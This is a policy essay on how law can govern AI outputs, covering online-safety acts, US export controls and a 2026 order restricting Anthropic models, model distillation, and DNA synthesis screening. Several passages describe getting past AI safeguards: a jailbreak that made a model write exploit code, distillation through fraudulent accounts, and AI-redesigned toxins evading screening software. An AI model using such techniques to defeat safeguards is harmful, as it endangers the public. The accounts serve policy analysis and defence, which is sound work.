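The Commission did not call ChatGPT an online platform. It gave that label to Reddit and Roblox on the same day because both let users spread third-party content to the public, as PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* reports. Under the DSA, an online platform is a kind of host that stores information and makes it public at a user's request. A ChatGPT answer differs because it is normally private and the model composed it.

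Stan argues that the platform label would have implied that a model's output is third-party material, and so would have given OpenAI the same protection from liability as hosts. This slightly overstates the label's effect, because Article 6 has its own test for whose information is at issue, and a court could still have decided that OpenAI had provided the answer itself. But the label would have given OpenAI a useful argument and weakened the Commission's position in any later dispute about who is responsible for what a chatbot writes.

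### British and Australian rules for chatbots

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a user-to-user service by whether one user's content "may be encountered by another user". It also covers search services and services that publish pornography. A chatbot escapes the Act entirely if it has no sharing between users, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Even when a chatbot is within the Act, many of its answers are not, as Ofcom's February update sets out:

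| Output of a chatbot | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| A picture that users share with one another | Illegal-content duties apply |
| An answer that draws on a web search | Illegal-content duties apply |
| A pornographic picture in a one-to-one chat | The provider must check users' ages |
| Any other one-to-one answer, with no web search or sharing | Not regulated |

Whether the Act covers a chatbot's dangerous advice can therefore depend on whether the chatbot searched the web before giving it. This distinction follows from the Act's definitions but has little to do with the risk to the user. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), the two ministers conceded that the Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI.

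The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers close this gap through regulations. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains that these could cover chatbots that answer only from their underlying model. The regulations could require providers to tackle illegal AI-generated content and stop people using their services to commit serious offences, and could give Ofcom powers to demand information and enforce the rules. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve them. The government argues that it needs to consult first because chatbots work differently from social networks and search engines.

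The power is optional, and on 9 November Smith still described the extension to AI services as a plan. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reports that critics think ministers have too much discretion, since they may rewrite any part of the Act to deal with illegal material made by AI.

The House of Lords had wanted to go further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. In *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, the law firm RPC expected the government to oppose this because it preferred regulation. Lawyers' summaries of the final Act conflict. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists such an offence, while Osborne Clarke mentions only the image-generator offences and says the Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating AI services. Osborne Clarke's account fits better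 with the government's stated preference.

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 uses a broader, catch-all category, the "designated internet service", which covers most websites and apps that let people access material, whether or not users share anything with one another. Under the Act, an industry standard in force since December 2024 applies to generative AI services that carry a high risk of producing the most serious material, and to sites that distribute models. Since March 2026, industry codes have also required companion chatbot services to keep children out of sexual conversations and away from material that encourages self-harm. A service can break these rules through a private answer that no one publishes.

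In November 2024, the Australian government also announced plans for a *digital duty of care*, which would require online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm instead of mainly reacting to complaints about particular items. This duty is close to the one Just Security proposes, but it would cover many harms besides unlawful images. Its effect on chatbots would depend on which services the legislation includes and whether the regulator could learn what chatbots tell people in private.

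## Export control of technical information

Takedown law seldom applies to an answer that only one person sees, but export control can, because it has long covered information passed privately between two people, such as in an emailed drawing or a telephone call. However, an exporter has to know what the information is and who will get it before sending it, and a chatbot's provider often doesn't know either.

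### Technical data, technology and licences

Two US agencies enforce most of these rules. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods that could also have other uses, such as military ones.

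ITAR and the EAR cover information as well as goods. ITAR covers *technical data*, which is information required to design, develop, produce or operate a defence article. The EAR covers *technology*, which is information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Neither definition depends on who or what produced the information, so Just Security concludes that both can apply to a model's answers.

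Information can be exported without crossing a border. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that if someone at a Texas company reveals controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the next office, the EAR treat this as a *deemed export* to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign.

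Both regimes exempt public information, but on different terms. The EAR exempt *published* information, including material on public websites, that people can obtain and pass on without restriction. ITAR's *public domain* exemption depends on particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research that is normally published. A fact on an obscure website may therefore be exempt under the EAR but controlled under ITAR.

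An exporter with a technical drawing first classifies it by finding its category on the control lists. It then establishes who is exporting the drawing, who will receive it, in which country and for what purpose. Under the EAR, these facts determine whether the exporter needs a licence. ITAR is stricter and requires government authorisation for almost any export of technical data to a foreign person, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The drawing doesn't change while the exporter waits for a decision, and an investigator can still check the classification three years later.

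### One answer through the procedure

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why a milling machine's spindle runs hot, and the chatbot suggests reducing the pressure on its bearings. The advice is harmless in nearly every workshop. But some high-precision machine tools are on the control list of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), so a conscientious provider would have to check whether the rules cover the advice.

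The provider would first classify the information. Most EAR entries control only information "required" for a listed item, which the regulations define as the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance. Advice about bearings might be what makes a machine accurate enough to be listed, or it might be unrelated to that accuracy, and the user never named the machine. Just Security estimates that an expert typically needs hours to decide such a question, while the chatbot answers in seconds.

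The provider could skip the classification if it knew that the advice was already public. That would probably be the case if the model had learned the advice from a handbook. But the model may have combined a handbook, a forum post and a patent into a recommendation that appears in none of them, and Just Security argues that such a synthesis can be new controlled information. The provider can't find out which it did by asking the model, because a model can't reliably trace its own sentences back to their sources. Public access to the chatbot doesn't make the answer public either, since the answer goes to one person.

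Identifying the recipient is harder still. The user's internet address may point to Toronto, but the user could be routing the connection from elsewhere, and an address doesn't show citizenship. The rules can depend on both location and citizenship. According to Just Security, a transfer to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, the same transfer to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and the law may forbid it altogether for a Russian in Russia. A provider could demand passports, but then everyone would have to prove their identity to get help with a milling machine. The provider knows the user's purpose only from what the user chose to type.

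Even if the provider decided it needed a licence, it couldn't apply for one before the answer existed. Companies do get licences in advance for a defined body of technology, for example so that a foreign engineer can join a project. That works because somebody has decided what the project is about, which nobody has done for a general chatbot.

The main obstacles to expert review are picking out the questions that need it and making those users wait for an answer. If a service answers a billion questions a day and one in a million needs two hours of an expert's time, experts would have to review a thousand questions a day. That comes to 2,000 hours of work, or 250 full-time experts, which a large company could afford.

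Software may eventually do the classification. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), tests language models on the task and describes the preliminary results as promising, but calls for tests with more realistic inputs and more kinds of items. Better classification still wouldn't help a provider identify the user.

### The Law Reform Institute's test

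The Law Reform Institute tested whether public chatbots produce controlled information. Its researchers asked models from four leading US developers plain questions about several categories of defence articles on ITAR's US Munitions List. They worked with an ITAR expert who had analysed for DDTC whether particular items fall under the regulations. According to Just Security, every model produced information that would likely count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The institute has not disclosed the categories, because a list would help people get round the rules.

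The test shows that this can happen, but not how often. Some of the answers may have been wrong, since nobody built anything from them. "Likely" reflects an expert assessment rather than a ruling by DDTC. But the researchers used no *jailbreaks* (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards), and a determined adversary would probably have obtained more. The result doesn't carry over directly to newer models, which may hold more technical information and also refuse more requests.

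### The provider as exporter

Export liability falls on the exporter, which the EAR define as the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". Boeing, for example, is the exporter when it ships aircraft parts abroad. Just Security argues that when a user in China gets controlled information from an American chatbot, the exporter is the company that developed the model and gave the user access. The user is the recipient, and only the company can add safeguards, screen users or withhold the service. Civil liability is strict, so the government doesn't have to prove fault, and a company would not automatically escape liability because a user had tricked its model.

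BIS took nearly the opposite view of cloud computing when a firm asked whether companies that rent out computing power export the data their customers produce with it. BIS (2009) reasoned in an advisory opinion that the exporter acts with the authority of a party that gets the primary benefit. That party was the customer, so the provider was not the exporter. A foreign customer could not be the exporter either, because the definition requires someone in the United States. Such a transaction therefore had no exporter. An AI company could argue that a chatbot's answer is also data that a customer produces with rented computing power.

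The analogy is weak, though. The customers in the 2009 case brought their own data, and the provider couldn't see which programs they ran. A chatbot's provider supplies the knowledge in its answers and can ordinarily read them. BIS later left room for this distinction. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found that a foreign user who runs a program on a US server receives no export of software, but added that "there may be export of technology in this context".

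A better objection is that nobody at the company decided to send this particular information abroad. Just Security replies that the company decided to deploy the model and chose its safeguards. That is a reasonable basis for a duty to take precautions, but strict liability for each answer would be harsh when the provider can't carry out the check that the law requires. Just Security says that zero failures is probably unachievable, and recommends stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies than for ordinary dual-use items. Its argument also covers only companies that both develop and deploy a model. If another firm builds a chatbot on the model through an API, that firm may be the only one that knows the user.

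The traditional procedure works much better for an AI company's own foreign employees, who may use unreleased models with fewer safeguards, because the company knows their nationalities and can restrict access before they start work. Universities and defence contractors manage the same risk with *technology control plans*, which combine staff screening, training, secure systems and audits. An AI company can also log what its staff ask the models.

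### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026, the Commerce Department avoided the question of individual answers by restricting whole models. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

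On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it exported or transferred either of two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, in News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). The requirement applied even to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed (Reuters, in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

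The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

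Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence without first making a public rule. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China, but those concerned particular counterparties. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the new order unprecedented.

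The two sides disagreed about the danger. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic maintained that the technique was narrow and exposed nothing unique to its new models. It reported that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If the company's own evidence is right, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could already get from China. The EAR allow BIS to relax controls when comparable items are available abroad, though only case by case.

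Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, and confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, which in his view they didn't have to do.

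Lutnick eased the restrictions on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos to listed organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. This resembled a conventional export licence, because the government knew who the recipients were. Fable, whose public users were anonymous, stayed offline.

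By the time Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon had reported, and it did so in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

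*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, and that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. The settlement depended on what the model would do for any user rather than on users' nationality, which had been the basis of the order and which Anthropic still couldn't verify.

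No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose software developers include Canadians in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company.

Members of Congress had to ask what the rules were. In the U.S. House of Representatives letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members had asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same capability and whether Commerce had judged them all by the same standard. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) that August, five senators were still asking how the administration would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk. Kessler told the committee that AI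 companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate before a release.

### Whether access is an export

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers what such an order could control. Model weights fit the law best, because the file containing them is the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when someone uses the API, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. Some of a model's answers might also qualify, if they contain information necessary for a listed item. Lutnick's letter instead covered all foreign use of the models, which is the hardest of the three to call an export.

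The difficulty is that a deemed export requires someone to "release" technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access is not enough, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review applies this to Fable, whose users send prompts and get answers without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. Even if Commerce was worried about the answers instead, most of them didn't exist yet, so access to them was also only potential.

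BIS had also told cloud companies for years that remote use was not an export. Besides the opinions of 2009 and 2014, it issued one in 2011 about foreign administrators who maintain cloud systems, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) summarise. DeButts (2014) described the set as completing the picture of how companies could serve foreign customers without export authorisation. The June letter is hard to reconcile with any of them:

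| Opinion | BIS's conclusion | Lutnick's requirement for Fable and Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Renting out computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, and the provider needn't ask about nationality | A licence for every foreign user |
| 2011 | Foreign administrators of a cloud service receive no deemed export | A licence for Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 2014 | A foreign user who runs software on a US server receives no export of it | A licence for use through an API |

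The conflict over staff is the least clear, because an employee who can open the weights file probably does receive technology. The 2009 opinion also had an exception under which a provider may need a licence if it knows that its service will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or missiles in certain countries. But that exception depends on what the provider knows about a project, whereas Lutnick's requirement applied to a Canadian lawyer's software as much as to a Russian spy agency.

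Commerce has a reasonable practical argument. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out long ago that a foreigner can use Photoshop on a US server just as if it were on their own computer. Likewise, a hostile intelligence agency doesn't need its own copy of Mythos to find vulnerabilities with it. But this is an argument for changing the law, and Congress has been considering such a change. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) treats the bill as evidence that BIS doesn't already have that power.

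### Copying a model through its answers

Commerce might still argue that access amounts to a release because users can copy a model without seeing its weights, through a method called *distillation*. The copier sends a very large number of prompts to the model (the teacher), saves the answers, and trains a second model (the student) to give each saved answer a higher probability.

If p is the teacher's probability distribution over answers to a prompt and q is the student's, the average training loss is

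−E_p[log q] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the teacher's answers, and training the student doesn't change it. KL(p‖q) measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's, and is zero only when the two are identical. Lowering the loss therefore moves the student's distribution closer to the teacher's, even though the copier has only text. In practice the copy is imperfect because the student learns mainly from the kinds of prompts the copier sent, and a small student may lack the capacity to match a large teacher.

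In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 670 exchanges per account, so an average account need not have looked unusual. An export official who read the answers one by one might have found nothing to control, since even ordinary answers about programming are useful training material. The value is in the collection, and a company that trains a model on it ends up with a new set of weights of its own.

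Anthropic responded by looking for patterns across accounts, sharing its findings with other AI companies and tightening its checks on some types of account. The legal response is less settled. Harvard Law Review doubts that the risk of distillation turns access into a release, and compares such access to *object code*, the form of a program that a computer runs. The EAR exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

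Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a report that the June order stemmed partly from fear that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos and might distil it. The report has a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue. If the fear was real, the published remedy, a classifier that blocks hacking requests, didn't address it, because it would let most of a distiller's prompts through.

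### Rules for chips and deployed models

A copier also needs chips to train the student model, and chips are much easier to control than a model's answers. Chinese companies can rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres without importing them. A BIS rule on remote access to such chips took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments.

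The licence requirement still applies to the chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export or transfer them if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a customer's parent company is headquartered there. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which score about 15,800 each. Linked data centres count as one, and the requirement also applies if an operator later switches existing chips to such customers.

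An operator can check all this before the service starts, without reading or classifying anything the chips produce. It knows how many chips it has, and a customer who rents hundreds of them signs a contract. The customer may hide its ownership behind a shell company, but export officials have dealt with that problem for decades. The same rule formally removed the control-list entry for model weights, the part of an AI system that best fits export law. The Biden administration had created the entry in January 2025, and the Trump administration had declined to enforce it.

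China's commerce ministry drew a similar line in a draft it published on 16 October 2026, which would control exports of 23 AI technologies. "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry" (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and APIs. A Chinese company that installs a restricted model in a Singapore data centre sends a file to a known place on a known date, and officials can license that transfer. A user in Singapore who opens the website of a model running in China receives only answers, which would not need a licence regardless of their content.

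The draft also exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. Although the list is not yet final, companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, ChinaTalk reports in "MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI" (October 2026).

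## Screening DNA orders and lists of dangerous substances

Like a chip exporter, a DNA synthesis company ships a physical object to a customer it can identify. A laboratory that wants to study a protein sends the company a *sequence*, the string of letters A, C, G and T that represents the DNA encoding that protein. The company makes the DNA and usually ships it within days. It can inspect the sequence before making the DNA, even if an AI tool invented that sequence an hour earlier.

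### How a company checks an order

*CRC-Screen* (2026) describes an order as a sequence plus some information about the customer. Companies that follow the industry's guidelines check both. They verify that the customer and institution are real and that the stated research makes sense. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites an estimate of only £0.95 per gene-length order, though it also names cost as a major reason many companies don't screen.

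Software then compares the sequence with a database of *sequences of concern*, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes, because many different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. If the closest match is a sequence of concern, the software flags the order and a human expert reviews it. A flag doesn't imply bad intent, since vaccine researchers often need DNA from dangerous viruses. The expert may ask the customer for more information before the company ships or refuses the order.

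Government lists name organisms and toxins rather than sequences, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, so someone has to decide which sequences belong to each name. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, built a shared database for this purpose. Many of a listed organism's genes are harmless, and these can trigger false alarms.

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out that the method relies on dangerous sequences resembling entries in the database. The comparison tolerates some differences, much as a perceptual hash does with pictures, so it catches close variants of a listed sequence. But a sequence that does the same harm without resembling any listed sequence would pass.

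### The Science study

A team led by Microsoft tested this assumption in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The team redesigned harmful proteins with openly available AI software and ran the resulting sequences through the screening tools that synthesis companies use. Microsoft compares the redesign to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning.

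The team generated about 76,000 variants of 72 proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool caught only about 23% of the variants. The 100% in that headline is the worst result, which was for variants of a single toxin.

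Most of the tools' makers then updated their software. Ticong puts average detection after the updates at 72%, while Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, give 97%. The two figures seem to have different denominators. The higher one covers only the variants that computer predictions rated as more likely to work like the original protein. It is probably the better guide to the danger, because a redesigned toxin that no longer works harms nobody, but it is only as good as those predictions. (Science News writes that the updated tools missed about 3% of variants, without mentioning this restriction.)

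Nobody made any of the proteins, so the study doesn't show that any variant would have been harmful. In Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, said that laboratory work would be an important reality check, but that treaties against biological weapons might rule it out. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins instead. Its results suggest that the AI tools it tested may not be able to change a protein enough for the updated software to miss it and still keep the protein working.

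That laboratory result appears in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the *Science* study. It tested whether four updated tools could still recognise the redesigned sequences from fragments. Two did so reliably without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than earlier ones. These results are reassuring about fragments but are weaker evidence about redesign, because the team chose only sequences that at least three of the four tools had already detected when given the whole sequence. The researchers conclude that the updated tools work against the design software in wide use today, and expect the tools to become less effective as that software improves.

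The team also withheld some of its data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, decides who has a legitimate need to see them. According to Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, no scientific publication had handled hazardous information this way before.

James Diggans, who heads biosecurity at the synthesis company Twist Bioscience, told Michigan Public that the company had referred orders to the police fewer than five times in ten years. He thinks the number of people attempting misuse may be close to zero. The figure excludes any dangerous orders that the software failed to flag, but it makes it unlikely that companies face a steady stream of clumsy attempts.

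### Screening by predicted function

A more direct method is to predict what a protein would do, even when its sequence is unfamiliar. In *Beyond sequence similarity*, Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026) argue that this is feasible and propose how to start. The group includes staff of screening companies, Microsoft and a US government standards institute.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. A short chain of 75 has 20^75 possible sequences, or about 4 × 10^97, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Very few would do anything useful or harmful. Abel and colleagues cite an estimate that even for a simple task, such as binding to one particular molecule, fewer than one sequence in 10^11 works. If the true share were close to that limit, about 4 × 10^86 sequences would still work, too many for any database to list. But working sequences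 have to fold into a stable shape and hold certain parts in the right positions, and these constraints produce patterns that an AI model can learn.

Abel and colleagues propose small specialist models, each of which checks for one known harmful function, so no model has to work out everything a protein does. A result could rule the function out, show that it is likely, or be too uncertain to rule it out, and an expert would review the order in the last two cases. They suggest starting with well-studied toxins, because researchers already understand the mechanisms of many of them and have published the relevant data.

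False alarms could quickly become a problem if companies ran many such models. Suppose a company uses 100 of them, each of which wrongly flags 1 harmless order in 1,000, and their errors are independent. The share of harmless orders that at least one model flags is then

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

An expert would have to review nearly one in ten harmless orders. Abel and colleagues expect this difficulty and suggest that companies might eventually combine predictions of several properties into one profile.

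Some current tools use some function prediction, but Wittmann and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no tool built around it was ready for operational use. Most laboratory data concern natural proteins or their close relatives, so nobody knows how well the predictions hold for very unusual designs. Experts also have to agree on which functions are dangerous enough to flag. The training data are themselves a risk, because a collection of altered toxins that still work would be useful to the people the screening is meant to stop. Abel and colleagues would therefore let only secure institutions see the data and give synthesis companies the finished models.

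### Why the checkpoint survives

An AI tool can generate any number of designs on demand and in private, but a design can't poison or infect anyone until somebody makes the molecule. The Science paper calls DNA synthesis a "choke point" for this reason. An order can be inspected because it exists before the DNA does, the company can hold it for as long as a review takes, the company reviews the same sequence it will make, and the order comes from a customer with a delivery address. The company also has to judge only the sequence in the order, not the other 10^97 possible sequences.

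Written advice has no equivalent stage. If a chatbot explains how to break into a company's network, the user can try it at once on a computer they already own. The same is true of advice on fraud, or on doing harm with things from an ordinary shop. Advice on biology is an intermediate case, because the reader may need synthetic DNA to act on it, and the supplier can refuse the order even though it never saw the conversation. AI providers' filters on biological questions are a separate, earlier barrier.

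Screening works only if people can't get DNA without it, and Ticong notes that some suppliers don't screen their orders at all. Laboratories can also buy *benchtop synthesisers*, machines that make DNA on the premises, so no outside company sees the sequence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends building tamper-resistant screening into these machines. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, objects that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of a news report from Science.

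### Screening law in the United States

American companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that after researchers synthesised poliovirus in 2002, private organisations developed screening software, which synthesis companies could use from the mid-2000s. The White House issued the first federal requirement in April 2024, which followed from President Biden's executive order on AI. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presents the requirement as a way to manage the risks of AI. Researchers with federal life-science funding had to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from suppliers that followed the framework.

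President Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 on biological research told agencies to revise or replace this framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, sets out what changes:

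- Suppliers can no longer simply vouch for themselves. They need certification, and must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- A benchtop machine must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
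- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole institution.

The rule for benchtop machines places inspection inside the device, at the moment of production. Without this rule, a laboratory could use the machine to avoid inspection. But the rule covers only new machines. According to 王, the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many already in use but doesn't require it.

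The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and applies only to people who receive federal money. Private companies and individuals without federal funding can still buy from suppliers that do not screen orders. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, said the change from voluntary to verified screening was real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. A later administration could revise the policy without approval from Congress.

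A law could cover every synthesis company. In June, GEN (2026) published an open letter in which life scientists, technologists, former White House officials and others asked for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Major synthesis companies have also endorsed legislation, which makes sense because firms that screen currently compete with firms that save money by not screening. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require every company that sells to US customers to screen orders, and would add audits and adversarial tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

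NTI identifies two bipartisan bills on the subject, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, and wants Congress to combine them. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records that the House bill dates only from 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

### Britain and the European Union

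Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and their customers in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission included screening duties in its proposed Biotech Act, which ARI (2026), a US campaign group, describes as must-pass. If the EU adopts the act, the duties would be binding whether or not a customer receives public money.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to have some effect abroad even without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers. But the measures in Britain, the United States, the EU and New Zealand all still focus on databases of sequences from known pathogens, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. Broader laws would mean more orders are screened, but wouldn't by themselves make screening better at detecting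 unfamiliar dangers.

### Drug laws that replaced names with definitions

Lists of chemicals have the same weakness. Michigan Public reports that some years before the Science study, researchers asked an AI tool for molecules with the properties of nerve agents, and it generated 40,000 candidates in less than six hours. The team did not make the molecules or publish their structures. A law that lists banned substances one by one could not keep up with that rate, although most of the candidates might not work or be easy to make.

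Drug laws had this problem long before AI, because chemists could slightly alter a banned drug and sell the result legally. Legislators tried three kinds of broader definition.

Britain has used *generic definitions* since the 1970s. The law describes a core molecular structure and the changes to it that are also forbidden, so one entry can cover thousands of substances, including ones nobody has made. A chemist can check a formula against the definition and get a fairly clear answer, which also helps chemists who are looking for a way round it. In April 2010, Britain banned mephedrone and a family of related stimulants. Sellers moved to naphyrone, which fell just outside the definition, and the government banned it in July. A definition can also be too broad. Britain's 2016 definition for synthetic cannabinoids covered many compounds of interest to medical researchers, and the government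 narrowed it three years later.

The United States added an *analogue* law in 1986. It treats a substance intended for human consumption as a banned drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a seriously restricted drug and its effect is also similar, or the seller claims that it is. Prosecutors no longer had to wait for an official to list each new variant. But the statute doesn't define "substantially similar", and chemists have no standard way to measure it. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado found the law too vague to apply to one particular stimulant, partly because scientists couldn't agree on how to judge the similarity. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew the substance was illegal or knew the features that made it an analogue, which is fairer to defendants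 but makes convictions harder to obtain.

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 defines drugs by their effect on the mind instead of their chemical structure. It bans the supply of nearly anything people take for that effect, with exemptions for alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and medicines. A Home Office review in 2018 found that shops had largely stopped selling such drugs openly, though some of the trade had moved to street dealers. The definition was hard to apply, even for the government's scientific advisers, who concluded that "poppers" were outside the Act because they affect the brain only indirectly. The Court of Appeal later rejected that distinction in a case about nitrous oxide.

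Screening by function would also shift the focus from names to effects, but it would probably create less legal uncertainty. A drug seller may not learn whether a substance is an analogue until a jury decides, and may go to prison for guessing wrong. A synthesis company can run the software before it ships an order, and a false alarm usually means a delay and some questions for the customer. The new American policy also makes NIST responsible for the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, so suppliers should not have to define "dangerous" themselves. A chatbot's provider has no comparable official test for a paragraph of advice.

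## Testing and auditing a system whose answers vary

A regulator that can't judge each paragraph of advice a chatbot writes could test the chatbot instead. Safety law treats most products this way. A car manufacturer fixes a design, a laboratory tests a few examples against a standard, and the approval covers every car of that design, so nobody inspects each journey. If the manufacturer later changes the brakes, the car needs more tests.

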